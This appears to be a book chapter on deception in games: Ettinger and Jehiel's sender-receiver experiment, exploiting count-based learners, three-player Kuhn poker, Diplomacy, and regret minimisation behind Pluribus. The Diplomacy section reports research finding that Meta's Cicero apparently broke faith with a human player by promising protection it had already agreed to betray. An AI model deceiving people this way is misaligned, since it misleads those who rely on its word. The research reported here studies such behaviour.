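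The mistake resembles what social psychologists call the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain people's behaviour too much by their character and too little by their situation. In a 1977 study that Ettinger and Jehiel describe, one person made up hard quiz questions and another tried to answer them. Those who answered thought the questioners were more knowledgeable than themselves, overlooking that the questioners had chosen subjects they knew about.

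An earlier version of the theory, Ettinger and Jehiel's *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), illustrates the error with Grimm's tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The kids' mother tells them that they will know the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. This is good advice in general, but the kids turn the wolf away twice and tell him why each time. By his third visit, he has softened his voice and whitened his feet with flour. The kids still take a soft voice and a white paw as proof that their mother is at the door, although they have taught the wolf how to fake both.

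The same paper works through a zero-sum game that Ann and Ben play twice. The table gives Ann's winnings.

| | Ben left | Ben right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann top** | 5 | 3 |
| **Ann middle** | 0 | 7 |
| **Ann bottom** | 5.5 | 0 |

With standard players, Ann plays top with probability 7/9 and middle with probability 2/9, and Ben plays left with probability 4/9. Ann averages 70/9, or about 7.8, over the two rounds.

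Suppose that Ann is equally likely to be a rational player, who knows Ben's full strategy, or a coarse one, who knows only how often he plays left over the two rounds together. Ben is also coarse. He knows how often each type of Ann plays each row, but not in which round. It is then an equilibrium for coarse Ann to play top twice, for rational Ann to play top and then middle, and for Ben to play left and then, if he has seen top, right.

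Ben knows that coarse Ann always plays top and that rational Ann plays it half the time. Both figures are correct. When he sees top in the first round, Bayes' rule gives coarse Ann a probability of

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3,

so he expects top again with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Right would then cost him 3.7 on average and left 4.2, so he plays right. But both types always open with top, so seeing it has told him nothing. The true chance of another top is only one half, and at that chance right costs him 5 and left costs 2.5.

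Rational Ann earns 5 + 7 = 12 and coarse Ann earns 8, so Ben loses 10 on average. He could have held Ann to 7.8 by playing the standard theory's mixed strategy, but he concludes from his averages that he can do better. To mislead him, rational Ann accepts 5 in the first round when she could have earned 5.5 by playing bottom.

In Crawford's model of D-Day, only players who follow a fixed rule lose, and anyone who draws inferences draws them correctly. Ben also draws inferences, but he wrongly assumes that rational Ann plays the same way in both rounds. That is his only mistake, and it makes precise the idea that deception requires a mistake about the opponent's strategy.

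### A game with one important lie

Ettinger and Jehiel took the idea for their experiment from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in western Europe during the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured several of its radio transmitters and kept using them to send Moscow accurate reports. The aim was presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a lie would do the most harm. The plan did not quite succeed, because the head of the network, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate after his arrest and sent Moscow a warning.

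Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, turned this into a laboratory game in which a sender and a receiver stay paired for twenty periods. In each period the computer picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows the number only to the sender, who reports it truthfully or falsely. The receiver answers with any number between 0 and 1 and then learns whether the report was true.

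The receiver earns 1 minus the squared distance between the answer and the truth, and a human sender earns the squared distance. Receivers therefore do best to answer with their honest estimate, so the distance between the report and the answer measures their distrust, or how likely they think it is that the report is false. A distrust of 0 means complete belief, and 1/2 means that the receiver ignores the report. Period 5, the *key period*, counts five times as much as any other.

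One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. Receivers knew this and knew that human senders lied about half the time. The experimenters ensured that rate by giving each human sender 9, 10 or 11 lies to use over the twenty periods, so senders could choose only when to lie. In the main treatment, the experimenters did not tell receivers that human senders profited from their mistakes.

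The experimenters ran 27 sessions in Paris, each with 18 or 19 people, most of them undergraduates. In a standard session, eight senders, two machines and ten receivers played the game five times. The experimenters multiplied all payoffs by 100 and converted them to euros, and participants earned an average of €15.45.

### What rational and coarse players should do

Ettinger and Jehiel use the term *deceptive tactic* for telling the truth in periods 1 to 4 and lying in period 5. Rational senders should use it sometimes, but not always. If every sender used it, receivers would believe everything in the first four periods and put the chance of a lie in period 5 at 80 per cent. The tactic would then earn a sender only 0.2 over the first five periods, or 20 points in the experiment. A sender who lied in period 1 instead would earn 3, because receivers would not expect the lie.

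The standard prediction is a *sequential equilibrium*, in which players choose a best response at every stage and always update their beliefs correctly. Human senders randomise when they tell their first lie, with probabilities that make every timing they might choose equally profitable. Once a sender has lied, the receiver knows that the sender is human, and the two play as in matching pennies. In this equilibrium, human senders use the deceptive tactic about 15 per cent of the time.

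The number of machines limits how many human senders can use the tactic. If deceivers outnumbered machines, a report in period 5 from a sender who had never lied would more often be false than true. Receivers would then believe the opposite of the report, and senders would do better to tell the truth. With one machine for every four people, at most a quarter of the human senders can use the tactic in equilibrium.

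Coarse receivers know only that human senders lie half the time, and they assume this rate holds in every period. Each true report therefore doubles their estimate of the odds that the sender is a machine.

| Period | Chance of a machine, given no lie so far | Distrust of the next report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

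Against such a receiver, the deceptive tactic earns 0.36 in the first four periods and 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 in the fifth, a total of 4.41. Lying at once earns 2.36. A rational receiver would grow more trusting for four periods but become suspicious in the fifth, when a human sender has the most to gain from lying.

In Ettinger and Jehiel's equilibrium, a quarter of the human senders and a quarter of the receivers are rational. Rational senders always use the deceptive tactic. Coarse senders don't see that a report affects how much the receiver will trust them later, so they lie at random.

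### Most receivers were not on guard

In the main treatment, human senders used the deceptive tactic 27.5 per cent of the time, nearly twice the equilibrium rate. Those who used it earned an average of 362 points over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 297. In equilibrium, both groups would have earned the same. In the published version, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), Ettinger and Jehiel report a rate of roughly 25 per cent across several treatments.

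So about 22 of every 100 senders used the tactic, and 20 were machines. A receiver who had heard four true reports faced roughly an even chance of a lie in period 5 and should have ignored the fifth report. But average distrust in period 5 was only about 0.28, almost the same as in period 4.

Ettinger and Jehiel grouped the receivers who had heard four true reports by how their distrust changed. In 59 per cent of 125 cases, distrust kept falling or stayed level through period 5, the key period. In 24 per cent, it fell at first and then rose in period 5, as it should for a rational receiver. The first group, who stayed trusting, earned an average of 627 points over the first five periods, while the second, more cautious group earned 701. A receiver who ignored every report and always answered 1/2 would have earned 675, more than the trusting group did.

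In some sessions, receivers also estimated the probability that they faced a machine. The trusting group's estimates rose smoothly, with no unusual change at period 5, the key period. The cautious group's estimates dipped slightly just before that period and jumped once the sender had told the truth in it. The cautious receivers had evidently worked out when a human sender would lie, and were not simply being more careful because more points were at stake.

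Each of the other treatments changed one feature of the game. In the table, a receiver counts as on guard if distrust rose in period 5 after falling earlier.

| Treatment | Use of the tactic | Equilibrium prediction | Points from the tactic | Points from lying earlier | Receivers on guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main treatment | 27.5% | 15% | 362 | 297 | 24% |
| One machine in ten | 25% | 7.5% | 355 | 297 | 25% |
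| Key period counts ten times | 19% | 18% | 675 | 403 | 30% |
| Senders choose how often to lie | 28% | 15% | 336 | 280 | 26% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs, games 1–2 | 21% over all five games | 15% | 386 | 278 | 17% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs, games 3–5 | 21% over all five games | 15% | 285 | 298 | 31% |
| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 15% | 353 | 316 | 18% |

The treatment with fewer machines is the hardest to explain with the standard theory. Halving the number of machines should halve the use of the tactic, because a good record is then weaker evidence of honesty. But senders used the tactic about as often as they did with more machines, and it was still profitable. When the key period counted ten times as much as the others, senders used the tactic almost exactly as often as the equilibrium predicted, but it was far more profitable than lying earlier, which should not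 happen if receivers understand what senders are doing.

Senders who could lie as often as they liked lied 46 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them lied at least once. In Wang, Spezio and Camerer's experiment, by contrast, senders revealed more than they should have. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that their senders were less truthful because the game was zero-sum.

### How good is the coarse explanation?

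The figure of three quarters comes from the senders' behaviour. If coarse senders lie at random, one in 32 of them will follow the deceptive pattern by accident. For 27.5 per cent of all senders to follow it, about a quarter must be rational. Ettinger and Jehiel assumed the same share for receivers, and 24 per cent of receivers were on guard. The match supports the theory because they did not choose the share to fit the receivers.

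The theory fits other results less closely. It predicts a distrust of 0.5 in period 5 for a quarter of receivers and 0.1 for the rest, which gives an average of 0.2, but the observed average was 0.28. It also predicts 235 points for lying early, well below the observed 297. Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this gap to receivers who had caught a lie and then tried to outguess the sender instead of answering 1/2. When they allowed for random errors and classified receivers by a statistical method, 58 per cent were coarse, so it is safer to say that most receivers were coarse than that three quarters were.

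Ettinger and Jehiel considered several rival explanations. Players may understand the game but make errors, less often when an error would lose them more. Error alone would produce the tactic only 3 per cent of the time, and Ettinger and Jehiel doubt that any version of this explanation would predict more of it than the sequential equilibrium does. They did not calculate this, so the argument is incomplete. Receivers might also have overestimated the number of machines, but they should still have become more suspicious in period 5. If players had overlooked the extra weight of the key period, senders should have used the tactic less.

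Level-k reasoning fits the results better, since a sender one step above random lying would use the tactic and a receiver one step up would behave like a coarse receiver. But it also predicts that some receivers will be almost sure of a lie in period 5, and the experiment found almost none.

When the game ended after period 5, use of the tactic fell to 5 per cent, about what random lying would produce. No theory explains this drop. In the sequential equilibrium, the last fifteen periods don't affect the first five, so senders should have used the tactic as often as before, and Ettinger and Jehiel's own theory predicts much the same. They suggest that senders may not have expected receivers to be naive when the most important period was also the last, but admit that they have no good explanation. This is a serious gap, because their theory is supposed to explain when people will save a lie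 for the moment it matters most.

Defenders of the standard theory can point to the receivers who knew what senders stood to gain. In their first two games these receivers fell for the tactic, which earned senders 386 points. By the last three games more of them were on guard, and the tactic earned 285 points, slightly less than lying earlier in a game. The two kinds of sender were then earning about the same, as the equilibrium requires. Receivers in the main treatment learned more slowly, though 36 per cent of those who had already met a deceiver were on guard, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not.

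The sequential equilibrium seems to describe beginners less well than experienced players who know each other's motives. Ettinger and Jehiel reply that beginners keep arriving. Their example, from Robert Cialdini's book on influence, is a waiter named Vincent. When the first guest in a large party ordered, Vincent would advise against the dish and suggest a cheaper one. The guests concluded that he was on their side and later took his advice on expensive wine. He could use the same trick every night because the guests at each new table had not seen it.

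The standard theory can account for telling the truth in order to lie later. It predicts that about one human sender in seven will do so, and that receivers who know this will still partly trust a sender with a good record. But it rules out the tactic earning more than the alternatives and most receivers failing to anticipate it. Both happened in the experiment, except among receivers who had some experience and knew the senders' payoffs.

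### Deceiving an opponent who counts

Coarse receivers rely on an average that someone gives them. Many people and computer programs instead work out such averages themselves by watching an opponent. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study how much a player can gain by exploiting this. Their everyday example is the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

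The victim in their model is a *count-based learner*, whose next move depends only on how often the opponent has made each move so far, not on the order of those moves. They focus on a simple rule of this type, which picks the move that would have earned the most against all the opponent's past moves. The rule is optimal if the opponent chooses every move at random with the same fixed probabilities, and a deceiver profits by choosing moves in some other way.

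They measure the profit from deception against what the player could earn through non-deceptive play, which they define as announcing a mixed strategy and keeping to it. The *deception bonus* is how much more the player earns from the best sequence of moves against the learner than from the best announced strategy.

One of their games is a version of matching pennies in which Ben, the learner, wins a chip from Ann if the coins match and loses one if they differ. He can also sit out, which gives him a tiny reward and Ann nothing. As in the ordinary game, the best strategy Ann can announce is 50–50, but Ben then sits out and she earns zero.

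But suppose she announces nothing and simply alternates, starting with tails. Ben plays heads when he has no evidence.

| Round | Ann's past heads and tails | Ben's move | Ann's move | Ann wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | sits out | tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | sits out | tails | 0 |
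| 6 | 2 and 3 | tails | heads | 1 |

When tails is ahead, Ben expects tails and Ann plays heads. When the counts are equal, he sees nothing to exploit and sits out. After a hundred rounds Ann has 51 chips, so her bonus is about half a chip per round.

Ann's strict alternation would be a mistake in ordinary matching pennies, and it works here only because Ben ignores the order of her moves. Ben's mistake is much like a coarse receiver's. He knows that Ann shows heads half the time, but he wrongly assumes that the chance of heads is one half in every round.

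There is no bonus if one of Ben's moves is best for him whatever Ann does, because nothing she does beforehand can stop him from making it. In other games the bonus can be arbitrarily large. When Ahmadi and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, they found a much larger average bonus in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could overlap.

The best deception can be very hard to find. If there are only a few possible moves, a computer can work out the best total for every combination of counts and build the optimal sequence from these, but this soon becomes impractical with more options. In one game with five possible moves for Ann and small payoffs at every stage but the last, she has to make 12,900 preparatory moves before she can win anything.

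Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence against this learner is *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve every problem in a huge class for which nobody has found one. Getting within any fixed fraction of the best total is also NP-hard, as is getting within *T*^α points of it in a game of *T* rounds, for any α between 0 and 1. They prove this even for zero-sum games, but leave open the case in which all the payoffs are small whole numbers.

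This result protects a naive learner less than it might seem to, because it concerns the hardest games, and Ann needed no calculation to take half a chip a round from Ben. Ben would be safer with a better way of learning, and Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies learning rules against which no deception bonus is possible. A person in Ben's place would probably notice the alternation within a few rounds.

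Under their definition, a bluff need not be deceptive. They regard randomising as a way of being unpredictable, not as deceptive in itself, and use bluffing in Kuhn's poker as their example. Ann would lose nothing by announcing that she bluffs with a third of her 1s, so her bluffs earn no bonus. Sobel would still say that she deceives Ben.

A poker player can also deceive by their definition, but it takes more than one hand. One example is bluffing to gain a reputation as a bluffer, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's second motive. Suppose Ann bluffs far too often early in the evening, lets Ben see it, and then bets only her strong hands. She is relying on a false expectation she has created, and she could not profit from the plan if she announced it.

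## Three-player poker: why equilibrium no longer protects a player

In the two-player zero-sum games discussed so far, a player who could not outguess the opponent could still play safe, as Annie Duke did against Erik Seidel. With a third player, an equilibrium strategy no longer gives that protection, even though the game is still zero-sum.

### What the two-player theory guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and the players' equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. In Kuhn's game, Ann can choose any of her equilibrium strategies, whichever one Ben expects, and still average at least the value of the game.

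*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) uses an old example, the Battle of the Sexes, to show how equilibrium can fail to protect a player in a three-player game. Ann and Ben each choose opera or football without consulting the other. They want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers opera and Ben prefers football. A third player, Cleo, makes no choice and loses whatever Ann and Ben gain in total, which makes the game zero-sum. The table lists the payoffs for Ann, Ben and Cleo in that order.

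| | Ben chooses opera | Ben chooses football |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses opera** | 3, 2, −5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses football** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, −5 |

Both choosing opera is one equilibrium, and both choosing football is another. In a third, each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5 and averages 1.2. Ann's equilibrium payoff can therefore be 3, 2 or 1.2, so the game has no single value for her. If she chooses opera because of the first equilibrium and Ben chooses football because of the second, both get nothing, and each wishes they had chosen differently.

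An equilibrium strategy also doesn't protect Ann from doing worse than in equilibrium. If she chooses the opera with probability 3/5 and Ben always goes to the football, she averages only 0.8. She could guarantee herself 1.2 by choosing the opera with probability 2/5, but she doesn't do that in any equilibrium.

Cleo is only a bystander in this game. When all three players compete, two of them can also gang up on the third. Suppose each player shows one side of a coin, as in matching pennies, and anyone whose side differs from the other two players' pays each of them a chip. If all three independently mix 50–50, everyone averages zero and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if Ben and Cleo secretly agree before each round to show the same randomly chosen side, Ann is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip a round whatever she does. Nash equilibrium does not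 rule out profitable changes that two players make together.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

Nash and Lloyd Shapley published the first solution of a three-player poker game, *Simple Three-Person Poker*, in 1950, in the same volume as Kuhn's paper. They used only high and low cards and returned each card to the pack before the next draw, so a player's own card gave no information about the other players' cards. If nobody bet, everyone took back their ante. Even with these simplifications, the three players had 81, 100 and 256 pure strategies. Ruling out strategies that fold a high card cut these to 18, 20 and 32, but Nash and Shapley still had to search for equilibria in 67 dimensions.

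A closer relative of Kuhn's game uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ann, Ben and Cleo each ante one chip, draw a card and act in that order. Each may check or bet one chip until somebody bets, after which the other two call or fold in turn, and nobody can raise. Each player has sixteen decisions, one for each combination of card and earlier betting, so 48 probabilities describe a complete set of strategies. Removing dominated moves, as Kuhn did, fixes 21 of them. For example, a player should never call with a 2 after someone else has called.

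Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, studied approximate solutions from a self-play program, guessed the pattern behind them and proved that it gives an infinite family of equilibria. In all of them, Ann always checks first. In the simplest, Ben always checks too, so only Cleo ever bets. She always bets with a 4 and, in one version, bluffs half the time with a 2. Ann calls only with a 4. If she folds, Ben always calls with a 4 and calls half the time with a 3.

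The same kind of indifference condition as before explains these frequencies. Suppose Ben holds a 3 and Ann has folded. He must pay one chip for a chance to win four (the three antes and Cleo's bet), so he breaks even if a fifth of the bets he faces are bluffs. He can infer from Ann's fold that she doesn't have the 4. Cleo has it in two of the remaining deals and bets in both. In one other deal, she has the 2 and Ann has the 1, and Cleo bluffs half the time. Bluffs therefore make up 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or one fifth, of her bets.

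When Cleo bluffs with a 2, she risks one chip to win three, so she needs both opponents to fold one time in four to break even. In four of the six ways to deal their cards, one of them has the 4 and calls. In another, Ann has the 3 and folds it. In the last, Ben has the 3 and folds half the time. So her bluff succeeds in 1.5 deals out of six on average, or one in four. On average, Ann and Ben each lose 1/48 of a chip per hand, and Cleo wins 1/24.

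### Moving money without paying for it

Ben can also bluff. In another part of the family, he bets a share β of his 2s after Ann checks, where β can be anything up to 1/4. He must then bet a share 2β of his 4s, so that Ann cannot profit by always calling with a 3. He must also call Cleo's bets slightly more often. When Ben bets, Cleo calls only with a 4. If she folds, Ann calls with a 4 and with half of her 3s.

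The average results per hand are

Ann: −(1/2 + β)/24

Ben: −1/48

Cleo: (1 + β)/24.

Ben loses an average of two chips over 96 hands, whatever the value of β. If he never bluffs, Ann also loses two and Cleo wins four, but if he bluffs with a quarter of his 2s, Ann loses three and Cleo wins five. Szafron and colleagues did not design the game to have this property.

Cleo benefits when Ben bluffs, even though she sometimes folds a winning 3 as a result. Taken alone, the bluffs cost her one chip over those 96 hands and earn Ann one, since Ann sometimes catches them. But Ben also has to bet half of his 4s. These bets cost Ann two chips, because she calls with some of her 3s, and save Cleo two, because she can no longer bluff into a 4 that Ben has checked. Overall, one chip moves from Ann to Cleo.

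In a two-player game, any chips that one player loses because of the other's bluffing go to the bluffer. In this three-player game, Ben's bluffs are correct, in that he could not do better by giving them up, but they move chips from Ann to Cleo. Ann can't prevent this by changing her own play, because she is already playing a best response. Ben's own winnings don't determine how often he should bluff, so a grudge against Ann would be enough to decide it, as would a promise from Cleo to return the favour when they change seats.

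Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, computed equilibria for several sizes of pack and pot. When the pack has more than five cards, players sometimes bet a middling card that works as a bluff against one opponent and a value bet against the other. The opponents' positions probably explain this, because only the first to respond has to worry about a player still to act.

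A bluff against two opponents also needs a larger pot to be profitable. In the four-card game, when a player bluffs with a 1, one of the opponents holds the 4 two times in three. Even if the opponents fold every other card, the bluff is profitable only when the pot is more than twice the bet. In Kuhn's two-player game, the pot only had to be larger than the bet.

### Losing with an equilibrium strategy

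Cleo's bluffs must add up to the right total, but she can make them with 1s instead of 2s. Her choice of card matters little to her, but it can cost Ben money.

Suppose Ben expects Cleo to bluff with 1s. In some of the equilibria where she does, he calls her bet with a 2 one time in eight after Ann has folded, in case she has the 1. But if Cleo is playing an equilibrium in which she bluffs only with 2s, she cannot be bluffing when Ben holds the 2, so each of those calls loses a chip. Szafron and colleagues calculate that Ben's average loss rises from 1/48 to 1/32 of a chip per hand. He would lose only 1/48 in any equilibrium in the family, but here he loses more even though each player is using a strategy from some equilibrium.

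Szafron and colleagues therefore recommend the strategies with the best worst-case results. Ben should bluff with 1s and 2s equally often, and Cleo should never bluff with a 1. On average, Ben then loses no more than 1/48 and Cleo wins at least 1/24, provided that everyone else also plays a strategy from the family. This guarantee is much weaker than Ann's in two-player Kuhn poker, which holds however Ben plays.

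A strategy without a guarantee may still do well in practice. Ganzfried and his co-authors entered one of the recommended strategies against ten programs that students had written for a class, using methods that ranged from hand-written rules to neural networks. Each group of three played matches of 3,000 hands in every seating order. The equilibrium program finished first without studying its opponents, winning about 281,000 chips to the best student program's 254,000. The result shows that equilibrium play can beat ordinary opponents, but some of these were very weak, including one that lost more than 950,000 chips, and none had any reason to form an alliance.

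### Who should catch the bluffer?

Ann and Ben both benefit if Cleo is afraid to bluff, but each would rather leave the calling to the other. Billingham (2018), in *Simplified three player Kuhn poker*, isolates this problem in a game whose rules leave each player one decision. Ann and Ben must check. Cleo always bets with a 4 and decides how often to bluff with a 1. Ann decides how often to call with a 3, and Ben decides how often to call with a 2 if Ann folds.

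When the pot is more than about 6.77 times the bet, this game has three separate equilibria. The table shows them for a pot of nine bets. The results are each player's average gain or loss, in chips per hand, compared with turning over the cards without betting.

| | Cleo bluffs with a 1 | Ann calls with a 3 | Ben calls with a 2 | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben does the extra calling | 20% | never | 40% | −0.058 | −0.058 | +0.117 |
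| Ann does the extra calling | 22% | 40% | never | −0.065 | −0.052 | +0.117 |
| They share it | 22% | 18% | 27% | −0.065 | −0.054 | +0.119 |

Ann does best in the first equilibrium and Ben in the second. If each plays the strategy from their preferred equilibrium, neither does any extra calling, and Cleo can profit by bluffing more. For pots of more than seven bets, Billingham finds no obvious reason for rational players to settle on any of the three equilibria.

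Billingham then modelled players who adjust. In one model, each player knows the others' current frequencies and gradually moves their own in whichever direction pays more. Cleo bluffs more, so Ben calls more, so Cleo bluffs less, so Ben calls less, and the cycle never ends. Either Ann or Ben ends up calling, depending on the starting frequencies. In a more realistic simulation, the players estimated one another's habits from the last 6 to 192 hands. If they adjusted slowly, they stayed fairly close to an equilibrium. If they adjusted faster and had long memories, their frequencies swung widely, and in one case Cleo earned about 9 per cent more than at the nearby equilibrium.

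In matching pennies Ann and Ben could go round in circles too, but either of them could stop and play 50–50 in safety.

*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) analyzes a game in which all three players may bet, but a player with a 1 must always check or fold. In three ranges of pot size, the game has three equilibria, and players who adjust in the same gradual way never settle at any of them. Depending on the pot size, their frequencies either repeat regularly or vary chaotically for a long time. Their average profits still stay close to those of one of the equilibria, so equilibrium may predict the players' profits better than their play.

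In these games, one player's power to move money between the other two also depends on the size of the pot relative to a bet. In the full-street version, Ben can move money between Ann and Cleo when the pot is exactly three bets, as in the game that Szafron and colleagues solved, but not when it is slightly larger or smaller. If only Cleo can bet and players can bluff or call with more cards, Ann can move money from Ben to Cleo whenever the pot is larger than 6.77 bets.

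Allies can exploit this. With a pot of five bets in that last game, Cleo can bluff at a range of frequencies without affecting her own profit. Ann and Ben each lose 1/24 of a chip at the lowest frequency, while at the highest Ann loses 1/20 and Ben only 1/30. If Cleo is Ben's ally, she will choose the highest. Ann can respond by calling with more of her 3s, which costs her nothing, but this only moves money from Cleo to Ben, which doesn't hurt them if they share their winnings.

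### Finding an equilibrium

Computers can solve two-player zero-sum games efficiently by linear programming, because Ann only has to find the strategy with the best worst case. With three players, how much she earns from an action depends on the chance that Ben does one thing and Cleo does another. That chance is the product of two unknown probabilities, and the equations for an equilibrium contain many such products. Finding a three-player equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called *PPAD*, in which a solution always exists but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it.

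Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote out the equilibrium conditions directly. Every action must either have probability zero or earn as much as the best alternative. A general-purpose solver then split the possible values into ever smaller regions and discarded those that could not contain a solution. The solver took 2.47 seconds on four-card Kuhn poker after Ganzfried had removed the obviously bad moves, but had found nothing after 24 hours when those moves were left in.

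The solver had trouble because some quantities in the equations had no upper limit, which left it an unlimited range to search. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) works out limits in advance. For example, a player can lose at most two chips in a hand and win at most four, so no action can be more than six chips worse than another. With each of eight combinations of limits, the solver found an equilibrium of the full game in 0.64 to 16.3 seconds. Without them, it found none in 300 seconds. Tighter limits didn't always help, and the fastest run used one of the crudest combinations.

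The exact method failed to solve the game in eight hours once a fifth card was added. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) compares approximate methods on packs of five and six cards. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the others' average past behaviour, improved quickly and then fluctuated. Ganzfried's own method, which reduces the total of what each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, improved slowly but steadily. Running fictitious play for 1,000 rounds and then switching to Ganzfried's method gave the best results. No player could then gain as much as 0.0001 of a chip per hand by changing strategy alone.

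Programs that learn through self-play can handle much larger games than these methods can, but with three or more players they have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium also doesn't settle which equilibrium to play. On the reduced four-card game, Ganzfried's 2025 method found an equilibrium in which Ann loses 0.021 of a chip per hand, while an older method found one in which she loses 0.028. Ben's result is the same in both, so Cleo gets 0.007 of a chip more per hand in the second.

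### Diplomacy: promises that nobody can enforce

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. A player usually needs someone else's support to take a well-defended territory, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. Everyone can see the whole board, so only the players' intentions are hidden, as the Allies' were before D-Day.

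For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues collected 17,289 messages from games between experienced players. Senders marked whether they meant each message to be truthful, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the messages were lies. A computer model that used the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players detected lies nearly as well as the recipients did. Rare lies can still be important, because a player can send dozens of honest messages to an ally and then win the game with one false one, much as the senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment told the truth until the key period.

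Players can also deceive without telling an outright lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which tests ways of detecting deceptive offers in Diplomacy, includes omissions among the tricks players use to get an agreement. Skilled players protect themselves by learning to recognise offers that sound too good to be true.

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at the level of strong human players. In 40 anonymous online games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than once. One part of the program planned moves for Cicero and its partners, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. The developers, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its plans after a discussion but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead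 opponents".

Later work challenged that description. Peter Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea and then promised to protect England there. The promise is hard to explain as a change of mind, because the agreement with Germany came first. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied two dozen further games and concluded that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and was still poor at deceiving and persuading people. Its scores are therefore weaker evidence of negotiating skill than they appear to be.

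Talk can matter in Diplomacy because the players share some interests, unlike the two sides in Crawford's game, who are simply enemies. France and Germany can both gain at England's expense, so each has some reason to tell the other the truth and some reason to listen. That shared interest can also make lying profitable, because France could not gain by deceiving Germany if Germany had no reason to believe what France said.

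Small poker models leave this out because their players cannot talk and a strategy describes only what each player does alone. The players still have a reason to form alliances, since Ben can choose whether Ann or Cleo gets a chip. In Diplomacy, he could ask both of them what they would offer for his help, accept both offers and then break one of the promises. He would have to choose carefully which promise to break, because the player he betrays will still be on the board next turn and can warn the other players.

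## Pluribus: bluffing learned through self-play at a six-player table

Most poker tables seat more than two players, so the lack of an equilibrium guarantee for such games is a practical problem for anyone who writes a poker program. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus without that guarantee, and it beat elite professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus learned through *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Its bluffs came from a simple rule for correcting past mistakes, without examples of human play or instructions on when to bluff.

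### Learning to bluff from regret

*Regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned than what the player actually did, with everyone else's play unchanged. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give the example of someone who plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. A player who always switched to the most regretted action would be easy to predict. *Regret matching* instead spreads the probability over all the actions with positive total regret:

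probability of an action = its total regret ÷ the sum of all the positive total regrets.

Actions with zero or negative totals get no probability, and if no total is positive, the player chooses at random. In the example, the player next chooses scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third.

A hand of poker contains many decisions, and a player cannot tell apart situations that differ only in the opponents' cards. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) adapted regret minimisation to such games. Its method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, keeps separate regret totals for each combination of a player's own cards and the betting so far. It multiplies each regret by the probability that the deal and the other players' actions would lead to that situation if the player always acted to reach it.

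Ann's decision whether to bluff with a 1 in Kuhn's game shows how an update works. Suppose that both players start by choosing 50–50 at every decision, and count the antes, so that folding loses a chip. If Ann bets, Ben folds half the time and she wins one chip, and he calls half the time and she loses two. Her average from betting is −0.5. If she checks, Ben checks half the time and she loses one chip. He bets the other half of the time, and she either folds and loses one or calls and loses two. Her average from checking is −1.25. Her 50–50 mixture averages −0.875, so her regrets are +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. Only betting has a positive total regret, so in the second round she always bets with a 1.

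Ben also learned from the first round that he does better by calling with a 2 or a 3 than by folding, so now he always calls with them. So Ann loses two chips every time she bluffs, but she would lose only one by checking and then folding.

| Round | Ann bluffs with a 1 | A bet earns | A check earns | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | −1.25 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
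| 2 | 100% | −2.00 | −1.00 | +0.375 | +0.625 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | | | |

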